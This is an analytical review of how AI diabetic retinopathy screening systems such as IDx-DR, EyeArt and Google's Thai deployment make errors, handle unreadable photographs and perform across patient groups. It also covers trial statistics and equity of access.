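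In a German study, Poschkamp and colleagues had an ophthalmologist read undilated photographs and compared the answers with dilated eye examinations. Among patients with readable photographs, the ophthalmologist found 78.2% of those with more-than-mild DR, with a specificity of 99.4%. Some of the missed disease was probably outside the frame or in a blurred part of the image. But IDx-DR found 90.2% in a slightly different group of patients, with a specificity of 83.0%, so some of what the ophthalmologist missed was probably visible to a reader more willing to flag disease.

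More photographs or a wider view would reduce missed cases. IDx-DR needs exactly two photographs of each eye, while RetCAD, the other system in the German study, accepts between one and eight. But each extra photograph takes time and adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Faint abnormal vessels

Some serious lesions are within the frame but hard to see. The network described in *An Automated Grading System for Detection of Vision-Threatening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) looked for preproliferative DR or worse, or macular oedema, and found 97.0% of referable cases in its developers' own validation photographs. Undetected IRMA, small abnormal vessels within the retina, caused 77.3% of its misses, according to the American College of Physicians' summary, *Spotlight on artificial intelligence and diabetic retinopathy* (2018).

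IRMA are hard to detect because they are much the same colour as healthy vessels. Haemorrhages stand out as dark marks and exudates as bright ones, but IRMA differ from normal capillaries mainly in their width and twisted shape. Shrinking the photograph can erase that difference. A vessel 8 pixels wide in an image 3,000 pixels across becomes less than one pixel wide when the image is shrunk to 299 pixels, the size Google's 2016 model used. IRMA are also much rarer than microaneurysms, so training sets contain fewer examples of them.

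These misses matter because IRMA are a sign of advanced disease that may soon become proliferative. They matter less in a system that refers patients at ETDRS level 35 or above, because an eye with IRMA usually has enough haemorrhages to trigger a referral anyway. The 2018 network had a higher referral threshold, so whether it detected IRMA could determine whether it referred the patient.

### Disease near the threshold

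The most common errors involve eyes close to the cutoff for a positive result. In the same 2018 study, 85.6% of the false alarms were eyes with mild or moderate DR that the network graded too high. In *Testing a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a Spanish study, 86.3% of the missed cases were mild and only 3.4% were severe. The system tested on Indigenous Australians missed seven cases of more-than-mild DR, grading them all as mild.

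An eye with one small haemorrhage scores near the operating threshold, so a slight change in focus or brightness can move the score across it. Eyes with many haemorrhages are much harder to miss because they score far above the threshold. The typical miss is therefore less dangerous than missing a diseased eye chosen at random. Vassallo and colleagues illustrate such a case in their Italian study of DAIRET with a single faint microaneurysm that was hard to see against the retina's background pattern.

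Near the threshold for referral, it is often unclear whether the software or the human was wrong. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, a Spanish system that proposes whether to refer a patient while a general practitioner (GP) makes the first decision. An ophthalmologist reread 328 cases that the software had proposed referring but the GP had graded as mild, and considered 306 of them (93%) referable. Most of these "false alarms" were therefore GP errors. The researchers had picked borderline cases, so the 93% would not apply to false alarms in general.

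They also reviewed the opposite disagreement, in which GPs referred patients whom the software would have cleared. There were 180 such patients among 22,962 screenings. Second-level graders found no DR in 150 of them and moderate or worse disease in only three. An ophthalmologist then found no sign of DR in the photographs of the one case graded as severe. These numbers are reassuring, but they include only patients whom a GP chose to refer, so the review left out any case in which the GP and the software both overlooked a lesion.

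### What looks like a lesion but isn't

DAIRET flagged 161 patients in whom the ophthalmologist saw no DR. Vassallo and colleagues checked the ophthalmologist's reports for other findings in those photographs.

| Finding in the report | Patients | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 81 | 50.3% |
| Image artefacts | 22 | 13.7% |
| Light reflections | 17 | 10.6% |
| Membrane or wrinkling on the surface of the retina | 13 | 8.1% |
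| Drusen, pigment changes or macular degeneration | 8 | 5.0% |
| Changes from short-sightedness, or wasting of the retina | 5 | 3.1% |
| Vessel changes not due to diabetes | 5 | 3.1% |
| Clouding of the cornea, lens or gel of the eye | 4 | 2.5% |
| Other | 6 | 3.7% |

The table lists only possible causes. DAIRET doesn't indicate which part of the image triggered an alert, and the ophthalmologist didn't know the software's result when writing the reports. To show that artefacts cause false alarms, the researchers would also have to count how often artefacts appeared in photographs that the software correctly cleared.

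The evidence that reflections cause false alarms is stronger, because it comes from several studies. A young person's retina has a shiny surface that can reflect the camera's flash as bright spots that look like exudates. In the Italian study, patients with reflections had a median age of 33, compared with about 65 for all patients. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system*, which tested software for ultra-wide-field photographs, white dots and reflections from the retinal surface caused more than half of the false alarms for drusen and hard exudates.

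Reflections probably explain part of DAIRET's poor specificity in people with type 1 diabetes, which often starts young. Its specificity for referable DR was 50.0% in type 1 and 78.0% in type 2. Vassallo and colleagues conclude that age alone doesn't explain the gap, because it remained among patients under 65. But that group runs from people in their twenties to people of 64, and those with type 1 were probably still much younger on average, so comparing patients in narrower age bands would be a better test.

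Sheen also caused false alarms in one of the first trials in ordinary general practice. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a system on 193 patients in Western Australia. The system flagged 17 patients, but only two had disease that needed referral. Many of the 15 false alarms came from sheen or poor image quality, according to ACP. The positive predictive value was only 12% despite a specificity of 92%, mainly because few patients had referable disease.

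Dust on the lens stays in place, so a speck that looks like a haemorrhage will appear at the same position in one patient after another until somebody cleans the camera. Software could detect this only by comparing successive patients' photographs. Artefacts can also hide real lesions. In the ultra-wide-field study, artefacts and clouding in the eye caused most of the missed findings, and a program that removed artefacts before grading reduced both false alarms and missed findings.

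Other eye diseases cause some false alarms. Drusen, the yellowish deposits of age-related macular degeneration, resemble exudates, and a blocked retinal vein causes haemorrhages much like those of diabetes. *Ocular biomarkers* describes a test of three algorithms on 433 people. In 99 of them, at least one algorithm reported diabetic retinopathy, and 29 of those 99 had neither diabetes nor prediabetes. A person without diabetes can't have diabetic retinopathy, so these 29 results were wrong. Two retina specialists then examined the photographs for other abnormalities that might have caused them.

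### Why "no DR" does not mean healthy eyes

False alarms of this kind sometimes lead to a useful diagnosis, but they are not a reliable way to find other diseases. IDx-DR did not flag six of the 11 participants in its trial who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Developers train these systems to distinguish photographs with DR from those without it. If most photographs with glaucoma are labeled "no DR", training does not teach a network to treat an unusual optic nerve as a warning.

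Many people screened also have other eye diseases. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a study in which 44.2% of people in a remote DR screening programme had an eye condition unrelated to diabetes. Many of these conditions will be minor, but glaucoma often causes no symptoms until it has damaged sight.

A negative result doesn't rule out mild DR. DAIRET gave 780 patients a negative result, which it labels "not suspected", and 75 of them (9.6%) had mild DR. These patients don't need an eye specialist yet, but they and their doctors miss an early warning that diabetes is damaging small blood vessels. "No referable diabetic retinopathy found today" would be a more accurate message than "your eyes are fine".

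### Unreadable photographs in Thai clinics

Google's deployment in Thailand is the best-documented case of good software working from poor photographs. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle return results in less than ten minutes. It had already done well on stored Thai photographs in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

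For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses who used a retinopathy screening system with patients. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set a strict quality standard to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting.

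When a system rejects 20% of photographs, more than 20% of patients can be affected. If each patient has one photograph per eye, the share of patients with at least one rejected is 20% if both photographs always fail together and 36% if they fail independently.

At first, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. Each image also had to be sent over the clinic's internet connection because the software ran on remote computers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that only ten had been screened in the first two hours.

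The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone asked the patient to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This kept the strict quality standard but shifted the burden from the patient to the specialist. The nurses reported that the system let them identify a positive result immediately and with confidence, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

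*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy in the national programme. The analysis included 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The reference standard was the grade agreed by retina specialists. The system found 91.4% of vision-threatening DR cases, with a specificity of 95.4%. Regional retina specialists, who read every image as a safety check, found 84.8%, with a specificity of 95.5%.

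These are strong results for software in ordinary clinics, and the difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). But the study excluded people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph at all. It also referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for DR, macular oedema, unreadable images or poor vision. That total doesn't show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph, the main harm Beede and colleagues had observed.

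The specialists' safety check also means the study didn't test the software on its own. According to a published comment on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, the trial left several supposed advantages as open questions, including whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend their referral.

### Refusing a photograph or guessing

Photographs were often of low quality in richer countries too. In one study, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken at American primary care clinics were unreadable, compared with 14.5% at specialty clinics, MDedge reports. The specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging, while medical assistants took the photographs in primary care.

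The software also rejects some photographs that human graders accept. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021) describes a Dutch test of 1,410 patients in which human graders accepted the photographs of 80.4% and IDx-DR accepted those of 66.3%, about 200 fewer people. The operators may not have properly used the system's prompt to retake poor images, so some of these rejections were probably avoidable. Human readers also disagree about whether images are readable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* examines an American programme in which the share of images that readers rejected ranged from 3% to 27%.

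The systems handle poor photographs differently. IDx-DR does not grade them. DAIRET has no "unreadable" category and always gives a result, and Vassallo and colleagues report that it mostly flagged the poorer images as suspected DR. RetCAD scores every photograph for both DR and quality, and suggests referral when quality is below 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. That cut-off may be too lenient, because the images that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable had an average quality score of 32.

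Guessing at an unreadable image is most dangerous when it clears the patient, because about half of patients with such images have significant eye disease, according to a study cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*. Refusing to grade the image is safer for these patients but sends many healthy people to a specialist. The system in the Indigenous Australian study classed as unreadable 98.5% of the photographs that the reference graders considered unreadable for DR, compared with 67.8% for the retina specialist. It also classed 5.5% of the readable photographs as unreadable, compared with 0.8% for the specialist.

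Researchers who count a refusal as a positive result change both accuracy figures:

new sensitivity = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × old sensitivity

new specificity = (1 − r₀) × old specificity

Here r₁ is the share of people with the disease who get no result, and r₀ is the share of people without the disease who get no result. The "old" figures cover only people with a result. For IDx-DR in the German study, r₁ was 41.5% and r₀ was 31.4%, so sensitivity rose to 94.2% but specificity fell from 83.0% to 56.9%.

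Under this rule, refusing more photographs can raise sensitivity but never lower it. A system that refused every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A buyer who sees only the sensitivity could mistake frequent refusals for skill at finding disease, so studies should report refusal rates separately for people with and without DR, alongside sensitivity and specificity.

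### New cameras and new patients

A model can also fail on photographs that look clear because of domain shift, a difference in cameras, patients or grading between the training data and the place of use. A new camera may make the retina look redder, blur the finest vessels or show a smaller area. The model's scores can then rise or fall while its operating threshold stays where the developer set it.

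The 2018 network that missed IRMA was also tested by its developers on Malay, Indigenous Australian and white Australian patients from separate collections. Sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, while specificity rose from 91.4% to 98.5%. A general drop in scores would produce this pattern, and a lower threshold might correct it. But the AUC also fell, from 0.989 to 0.955, so the network was somewhat worse at ranking these patients' eyes by disease, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

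Photographs from handheld cameras are harder for the systems to grade. The cameras are difficult to hold steady, and using them without dilating the pupils reduces the share of gradable photographs by about 20%, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. The largest comparison of algorithms, *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, used 1,248 handheld photographs of 156 patients. Across the algorithms, sensitivity for referable DR averaged 77.5% but ranged from 13.3% to 96.7%, and specificity ranged from 20.0% to 100%.

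The 21 algorithms received the same photographs, so the camera alone can't explain such a wide range. Some algorithms worked well on handheld images and others were nearly useless on them. Sixteen graded every image, while one of the other five rejected 28.2%. A clinic that plans to use a handheld camera therefore needs test results for its own combination of camera and software.

EyeArt's results also vary from place to place. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a 2025 pilot study in Oslo, EyeArt detected 89.7% of referable DR with a specificity of 83.0%, compared with 98.2% and 60.2% in London. Different software versions and referral standards may explain much of the gap.

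Ahmed (2026) reviewed 30 studies in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* and also concluded that the systems are not interchangeable and that taking good photographs with portable cameras is still difficult in practice. The review is weak evidence on its own because one person selected and assessed all the studies.

### Can the software tell when it is unsure?

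A quality check determines whether the software should grade a photograph, but not how far to trust the grade. Poschkamp and colleagues argue that systems should report both. In their data, RetCAD was more accurate on higher-quality photographs, so a low quality score could at least come with a warning that the result is less reliable.

The simplest method is to treat scores near the threshold as uncertain. If a system refers patients who score above 0.30, it could send everyone who scores between 0.20 and 0.40 to a human reader. This would catch many of the borderline errors over single haemorrhages, but human readers would have more images to grade.

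Another method compares several networks trained on the same task. Suppose ten networks all give one eye a score of 0.30, while for a second eye five give 0.05 and five give 0.55. Both eyes average 0.30, but the networks' scores differ widely for the second, so a human should look at it. In *Ocular biomarkers*, three separate algorithms often gave different results. Of the 99 people flagged for DR, 57 were positive on only one algorithm and 14 on all three. Comparing networks won't reveal a mistake that they all make, as they may if they were trained on the same faulty grades.

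A third approach, conformal prediction, can give a range of grades instead of a single one. Developers use a separate set of graded photographs to set how wide the range must be to include the correct grade in, for example, 90% of cases. A clear photograph might get "no DR" and a doubtful one "mild or moderate". Clinics would most need this guarantee under domain shift, but it can fail then because the 90% holds only if new patients resemble those in the developers' set.

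*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a 2025 model that marks the regions behind its answer and scores the strength of the evidence in each. Two clinicians looked at photographs labelled "healthy" in which the model was very confident of DR. In one, they thought the suspicious spots were particles floating in the gel of the eye, so the model was wrong. In two others, both clinicians saw microaneurysms, so the label was probably the mistake. Because the model was very confident in all three cases, a confidence score couldn't have separated them, but the marked regions let a person do so within seconds.

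### Errors after clearance

Most of these errors were found because doctors looked at the photographs regardless of the software's result. GPs did this in Spain, an ophthalmologist in Italy and retina specialists in Thailand. When the systems are used autonomously in the US, nobody routinely does this, and the one adverse-event report on the FDA's tracking page doesn't show how often the cleared products miss oedema or IRMA.

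Studies of the same brands in European clinics fill only part of this gap. The Dutch and German tests of IDx-DR are most informative about refusals, and the Oslo test of EyeArt was a pilot. The German researchers examined cleared patients through dilated pupils and found more-than-mild DR in 18 whom IDx-DR had graded lower. They did not report a separate result for macular oedema, the disease most likely to be missed in a flat photograph.

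## Do some groups of patients get worse results or less access?

Retinal screening can be unequal in three ways. The software may miss more disease in one group of patients than in another, it may fail to produce a result more often for one group, or some patients may never be tested. Improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others. At Johns Hopkins Medicine in Maryland, for example, clinics that adopted LumineticsCore examined many more of their Black patients, but the study that found this did not check whether the software was equally accurate for everyone.

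### How pigment and age change the photograph

The retina is almost transparent, so its colour in a photograph comes largely from the layers behind it. These contain melanin, the pigment that also colours skin and hair, and more melanin makes the background darker. Against a darker background, a dark red haemorrhage should stand out less and a yellow exudate more, which could make software miss some lesions and over-report others. There is little direct evidence of this in diabetic retinopathy. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) cites a related case from age-related macular degeneration, where a model raised more false alarms in people with a gene variant linked to retinal pigment.

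Age affects the photograph differently. Pupils shrink with age, so less light reaches the retina and the picture is dim. A cataract, a clouding of the lens, scatters light and tints the image yellow, so small lesions and pale exudates are harder to see. These effects may be why MONA's sensitivity in London was about ten percentage points lower in the oldest patients than in the middle-aged.

More training examples should help a model that was trained on few dark or yellowish photographs, but they can't reveal a lesion that a cataract has hidden.

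### A model that never saw disease in a dark retina

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics*, Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2021) deliberately created an accuracy gap to study how missing training examples cause one. They used the Kaggle EyePACS photographs, which have no ethnicity labels, so a clinician labelled 1,555 of them as coming from "lighter-skin" or "darker-skin" people, based on background colour, artery width and optic disc shape, and set doubtful cases aside. A network then extended these labels to the rest of the collection. It agreed with the clinician on 89% of the photographs used to check it.

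The researchers trained a second network to recognise moderate or worse DR. Its training and tuning photographs showed 10,660 light retinas with referable disease, 5,330 light retinas without it and 5,330 dark retinas without it, but no dark retinas with referable disease. The test set had 100 photographs of each of the four kinds.

The network found 85% of the referable disease in light retinas and 35% in dark ones. In its training data, none of the dark retinas and two-thirds of the light ones had referable disease, so the network could reduce its training errors by using colour as a clue.

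Burlina and colleagues then used an image generator to make 10,660 artificial photographs of dark retinas with referable disease. They tried both darkening artificial retinas that had lesions and adding lesions to artificial retinas that were dark.

| Training data | Accuracy, light | Accuracy, dark | Sensitivity, light | Sensitivity, dark | Specificity, light | Specificity, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
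| No diseased dark retinas | 73.0% | 60.5% | 85% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| Synthetic images made by darkening diseased retinas | 78.5% | 71.0% | 74% | 56% | 83% | 86% |
| Synthetic images made by adding lesions to dark retinas | 72.0% | 71.5% | 78% | 58% | 66% | 85% |

The researchers judged fairness by accuracy, and adding lesions cut the accuracy gap from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5 (72.0% versus 71.5%). But half of the test photographs showed referable disease, so accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity was still 20 points lower for dark retinas, and higher specificity offset this in the average. That higher specificity does not help patients with dark retinas whose disease the network misses.

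A small accuracy gap between groups isn't a good enough goal on its own. Adding lesions gave a smaller gap than darkening diseased retinas, but only because it was less accurate for light retinas (72.0% against 78.5%). Accuracy for dark retinas was practically the same. A developer who chose the method with the smallest gap would make the software worse for one group without helping the other. With only 200 test photographs per group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points, so this difference between the methods may be partly chance.

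On another 6,291 real photographs labelled as dark retinas with referable disease, the synthetic images raised sensitivity from 38% to 53% with one method and 50% with the other. The network still missed about half of the cases.

The experiment shows how a gap can arise, but it doesn't measure the gap in any product, because few real training sets would lack a whole category of patients, and the Kaggle set doesn't. Burlina and colleagues report that about 5.4% of the people in it (roughly 2,400) are African American and that 1.3% (roughly 580) are African Americans with referable disease. At two photographs each, those 580 people would supply fewer than 1,200 images, yet the researchers labeled more than 6,000 images as diseased dark retinas. The labels therefore describe how a retina looks and are a poor stand-in for ethnicity.

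Converting the photographs to black and white would not stop a network from learning such shortcuts. *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that AI can predict racial identity from colourless maps of the retinal blood vessels. Another approach is to train the network so that the patient's race cannot be inferred from its internal description of a photograph. *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* describes a DR study that did this, but Burlina and colleagues warn that such methods can substantially lower overall performance.

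### Who is missing from the datasets

*Bias and Non-Diversity of Big Data in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacoba, Celi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 45% of the world's population has no readily accessible eye images that represent it. *The Ethical and Societal Considerations for the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* reports that about 96% of participants were white in AREDS, a large trial whose photographs many eye researchers have used to train models. None of the six public diabetic retinopathy datasets compared earlier comes from Africa, although prevalence is highest there, at 36%, in the figures that Rajesh and colleagues cite.

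Fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets report patient characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to Rajesh and colleagues. Without this information, nobody can check whether a model trained on such a dataset works equally well for everyone.

Health services can partly reduce this problem by testing software on their own patients. In *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System for the Referral* (Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the state government of Jalisco in Mexico compared its own system with EyeArt on 1,046 local patients whose data had not been used to develop either system. Local testing is good practice, but buyers should prefer tests run by someone who didn't build any of the systems being compared.

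### Measuring pigment instead of ethnicity

Rajesh and colleagues developed a retinal pigment score that researchers can calculate from the photograph alone. A program discards poor-quality images and masks out the blood vessels and optic disc. It then averages the colour of the remaining background and converts the result into a single number, which is higher for more pigmented retinas. The program ignores brightness so that a strong flash isn't mistaken for pale pigment.

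The researchers applied the score to 44,320 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. Of these people, 92% were white. The median score was −0.8, and half scored between −9.9 and 10.4. The median was 27.9 for Indigenous Australians, 29.8 in a Chinese dataset and 40.2 in a Tanzanian one. The score has a plausible biological basis, since 17 of the 20 genetic regions linked to it also affect the colour of hair, skin or eyes.

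Ethnicity did not reliably predict the colour of a person's retina. When the researchers divided the UK Biobank pigmentation scores into fifths, every ethnic group had photographs in every fifth, except that the least pigmented fifth included no Chinese participants.

If software misses a larger share of disease in Black patients than in White patients, the pigment score could help explain why. Retinal colour is a likely cause if sensitivity falls steadily as the score rises, whatever the patient's ethnicity. If the gap remains between Black and White patients with the same score, researchers should look for another cause, such as cataracts or a different mix of disease. They could also apply the score to image collections without ethnicity labels, such as the Kaggle set.

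The score isn't ready for that job yet. Scores from different cameras are comparable only after researchers fit them to a common scale. Rajesh and colleagues say they have not yet assessed the score in diseased eyes, and their Tanzanian and Australian photographs showed mild DR at most. Large haemorrhages or laser scars could change the average colour. The program also discarded 45% of the UK Biobank photographs, so researchers can learn little from the score about the poor-quality images on which screening software performs worst.

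### What "no significant difference" can hide

Abràmoff and colleagues report that their trial of the handheld LumineticsGo system found no racial, ethnic or sex bias. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* makes a similar claim for the original IDx-DR trial. But a trial can easily miss a real gap between groups, because sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease, and the trial may include few of them from a minority group.

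In the handheld trial, 98 of the 567 people analysed were Black, and 221 of the 567 had more-than-mild DR. If the disease was equally common in all groups, about 38 Black participants had it, compared with 183 others. Suppose the software's true sensitivity is 82% in the others and 72% in Black patients, which would mean 100 extra missed cases for every 1,000 Black patients with the disease. The standard error of the measured gap is

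√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 183 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 38) = 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points

To be significant at the usual 5% level, the measured gap has to be about 1.96 times this, or 15 points. Such a trial would detect a true gap of 10 points only about a quarter of the time, and a seven-point gap, like the one found for DRISTi in London, about 15% of the time. The IDx-DR trial was larger, but on the same assumptions it would have detected a ten-point gap only about a third of the time.

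The number of people with the disease that a trial needs in each of two equal groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. For 82% and 72%, n is about 274. At a prevalence of 19%, which is what IDx-DR's ordinary recruits had, a trial would have to enrol about 1,440 Black participants, more than twice as many people as the handheld trial enrolled in total. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,020 people with the disease in each group.

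Abràmoff and colleagues tested for bias by counting each eye separately, which gave them more observations than this calculation assumes, but the gain is limited because a person's two eyes tend to have similar disease. The p-values for differences between men and women were 0.066 for sensitivity and 0.057 for specificity, both just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The researchers point out that adjusting for the number of comparisons would make these differences even less significant. That adjustment guards against reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but it also makes a real one easier to miss, which is the concern here.

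A confidence interval for the gap would be much more informative than a p-value. Even if the handheld trial had measured the same sensitivity in Black and other participants, the interval would have run from about 13 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show equal performance. The London study could detect much smaller gaps because it had more than 24,000 referable cases.

### Who gets no result

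Age seems to matter most here. In a trial at a children's diabetes centre, IDx-DR gave a result to all 81 young people without eye drops. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of images were ungradable at an American programme for adults that used the same software, also without drops. The staff and clinics were also different, but the difference in results is consistent with older people having smaller pupils and more cataracts, which make photographs less clear. The people left out of the handheld trial's analysis were also older than the rest.

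Race may also play a part. The IDx-DR trial left out Black participants about twice as often as others, and its authors did not break down the reasons.

Accuracy figures can look good even for a group that often gets no result, because a clinic that refers everyone with unreadable photographs won't miss their disease if they all attend. But those patients have to make a second trip that others avoid. For an older person who can't drive, that removes much of the benefit of being tested at the family doctor's. Offering older patients eye drops from the start would probably help, though it would make the visit longer and blur their vision for some hours.

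### Who gets the test

People at high risk are often the least likely to have regular eye examinations. Indigenous Australians have more than five times the rate of vision impairment from diabetes, and almost half are screened less often than national guidelines recommend, according to *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*.

The clearest evidence that software can improve access comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). The trial enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes who had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. Using IDx-DR in this group counted as research because its American label starts at age 22. Half had their eyes photographed and analysed during a visit to the diabetes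 clinic. The others got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 in the software group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

The test took place at a clinic the patients were already visiting, which helps explain the 100% completion rate. A camera in the same room with a human grader elsewhere might have done as well, and Wolf and colleagues agree that future studies should make that comparison. Still, the 22% completion rate with ordinary referral is strikingly low, given that those families had just heard why the examination was important.

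Before the trial, 35 of the participants had never had an eye examination. Of these, 63% were Black and 83% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 28% and 37% of those who had been examined. Much of this difference came from how long they had had diabetes, a median of 1.4 years in the never-examined group and 7.3 years in the other. Duration was the only factor that remained significant after adjustment for the rest. But with 35 people in one group, the adjusted analysis could easily have missed an effect of race or income.

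The best evidence for adults is *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024), which compared Johns Hopkins primary care clinics that introduced LumineticsCore between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that did not. The clinics with the software served poorer patients, with an average household income of about $63,000 in 2019, compared with $90,000 at the other clinics. The table shows the share of patients with diabetes who had an eye examination that year, either by the software or by an ophthalmologist.

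| Patients | Software clinics, 2019 | Software clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
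| Least deprived quarter of neighbourhoods | 53.7% | 53.7% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Most deprived quarter of neighbourhoods | 45.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 38.4% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the examination rate rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics with the software than at the others (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). Black patients, people with Medicaid and people in the most deprived neighbourhoods gained more than average.

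Huang and colleagues highlight that the gap in examination rates between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 to 3.5 points. But the software clinics had only 190 Asian patients in 2019, and there was initially no gap between Black and White patients. By 2021, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have had an examination. The largest gain for any racial group, 19 points among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, is very weak evidence because it is based on 15 patients in one year and 13 in the other.

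The clinics were not chosen at random, and the pandemic fell between the two years, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Even with the software, 45% of patients did not get an examination. People who preferred a language other than English gained little, though there were too few of them to be sure. Huang and colleagues suggest that distrust of AI or worries about data may limit uptake in some groups. For patients who preferred another language, the lack of a translated explanation of the test seems at least as likely a reason.

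Few American clinics offer the software. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes research by Shah and colleagues, who searched the records of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. Only 0.09% had a billing record for the autonomous test. The rate was 58.0 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while use of older forms of remote imaging nearly tripled.

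Almost half of the patients who had the autonomous test were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. More than 80% of the patients who had the autonomous test were from the South. The software seems to have reached Black patients, but only about 3,400 patients had the test, so a few large health systems could account for the whole pattern. The billing records also miss any test that a clinic did not bill under the code for autonomous testing.

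Citing insurance claims, Abràmoff and colleagues describe LumineticsCore as the fastest-growing medical AI by number of patients. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* lists the DR code among the five AI codes with the most Medicare patients from 2018 to 2023. Use can still be tiny despite these rankings, because most medical AI has few users. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt the software because they often lack the money, staff and space. If that continues, the test could widen the gap between richer and poorer areas even while it narrows gaps inside the clinics that have it.

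### After a positive result

In ACCESS, the software flagged 25 of the 81 young people, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the 64% is a share of only those who had just heard that they had a problem, while the 22% is a share of the whole group. In total, 16 of 81 people in the software group saw an eye care provider, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group. The software therefore didn't send more people to specialists, but the people it sent were more likely to need one, since none of the 18 in the referral group had diabetic eye disease.

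Even so, many of the 25 were probably false alarms. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which fits 10 true cases and 15 false positives. The published figures don't show how many of the 10 were among the 16 who attended. The nine who did not attend were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, though with such small numbers this could be chance.

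A trial in Rwanda, called RAIDERS, tested whether people are more likely to attend a referral if they get their screening result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the software screened 827 people and found 275 who met the criteria for referral. Half of the 275 learned their result on the spot, and the others heard three to five days later, after human grading. Leigh and colleagues report that 51.5% of the immediate group (70 of 136) and 39.6% of the delayed group (55 of 139) attended their referral (p = 0.048). The evidence is fairly weak, because with one fewer attender in the immediate group the p-value would have been about 0.06.

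Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies, including ACCESS and RAIDERS, and found with low certainty that people referred after AI-assisted screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Some of the programmes also sent reminders or phoned patients to book the appointment, which would help after any kind of screening. The largest gains came from studies like ACCESS, where the comparison group was everyone with diabetes, most of whom had no known eye disease.

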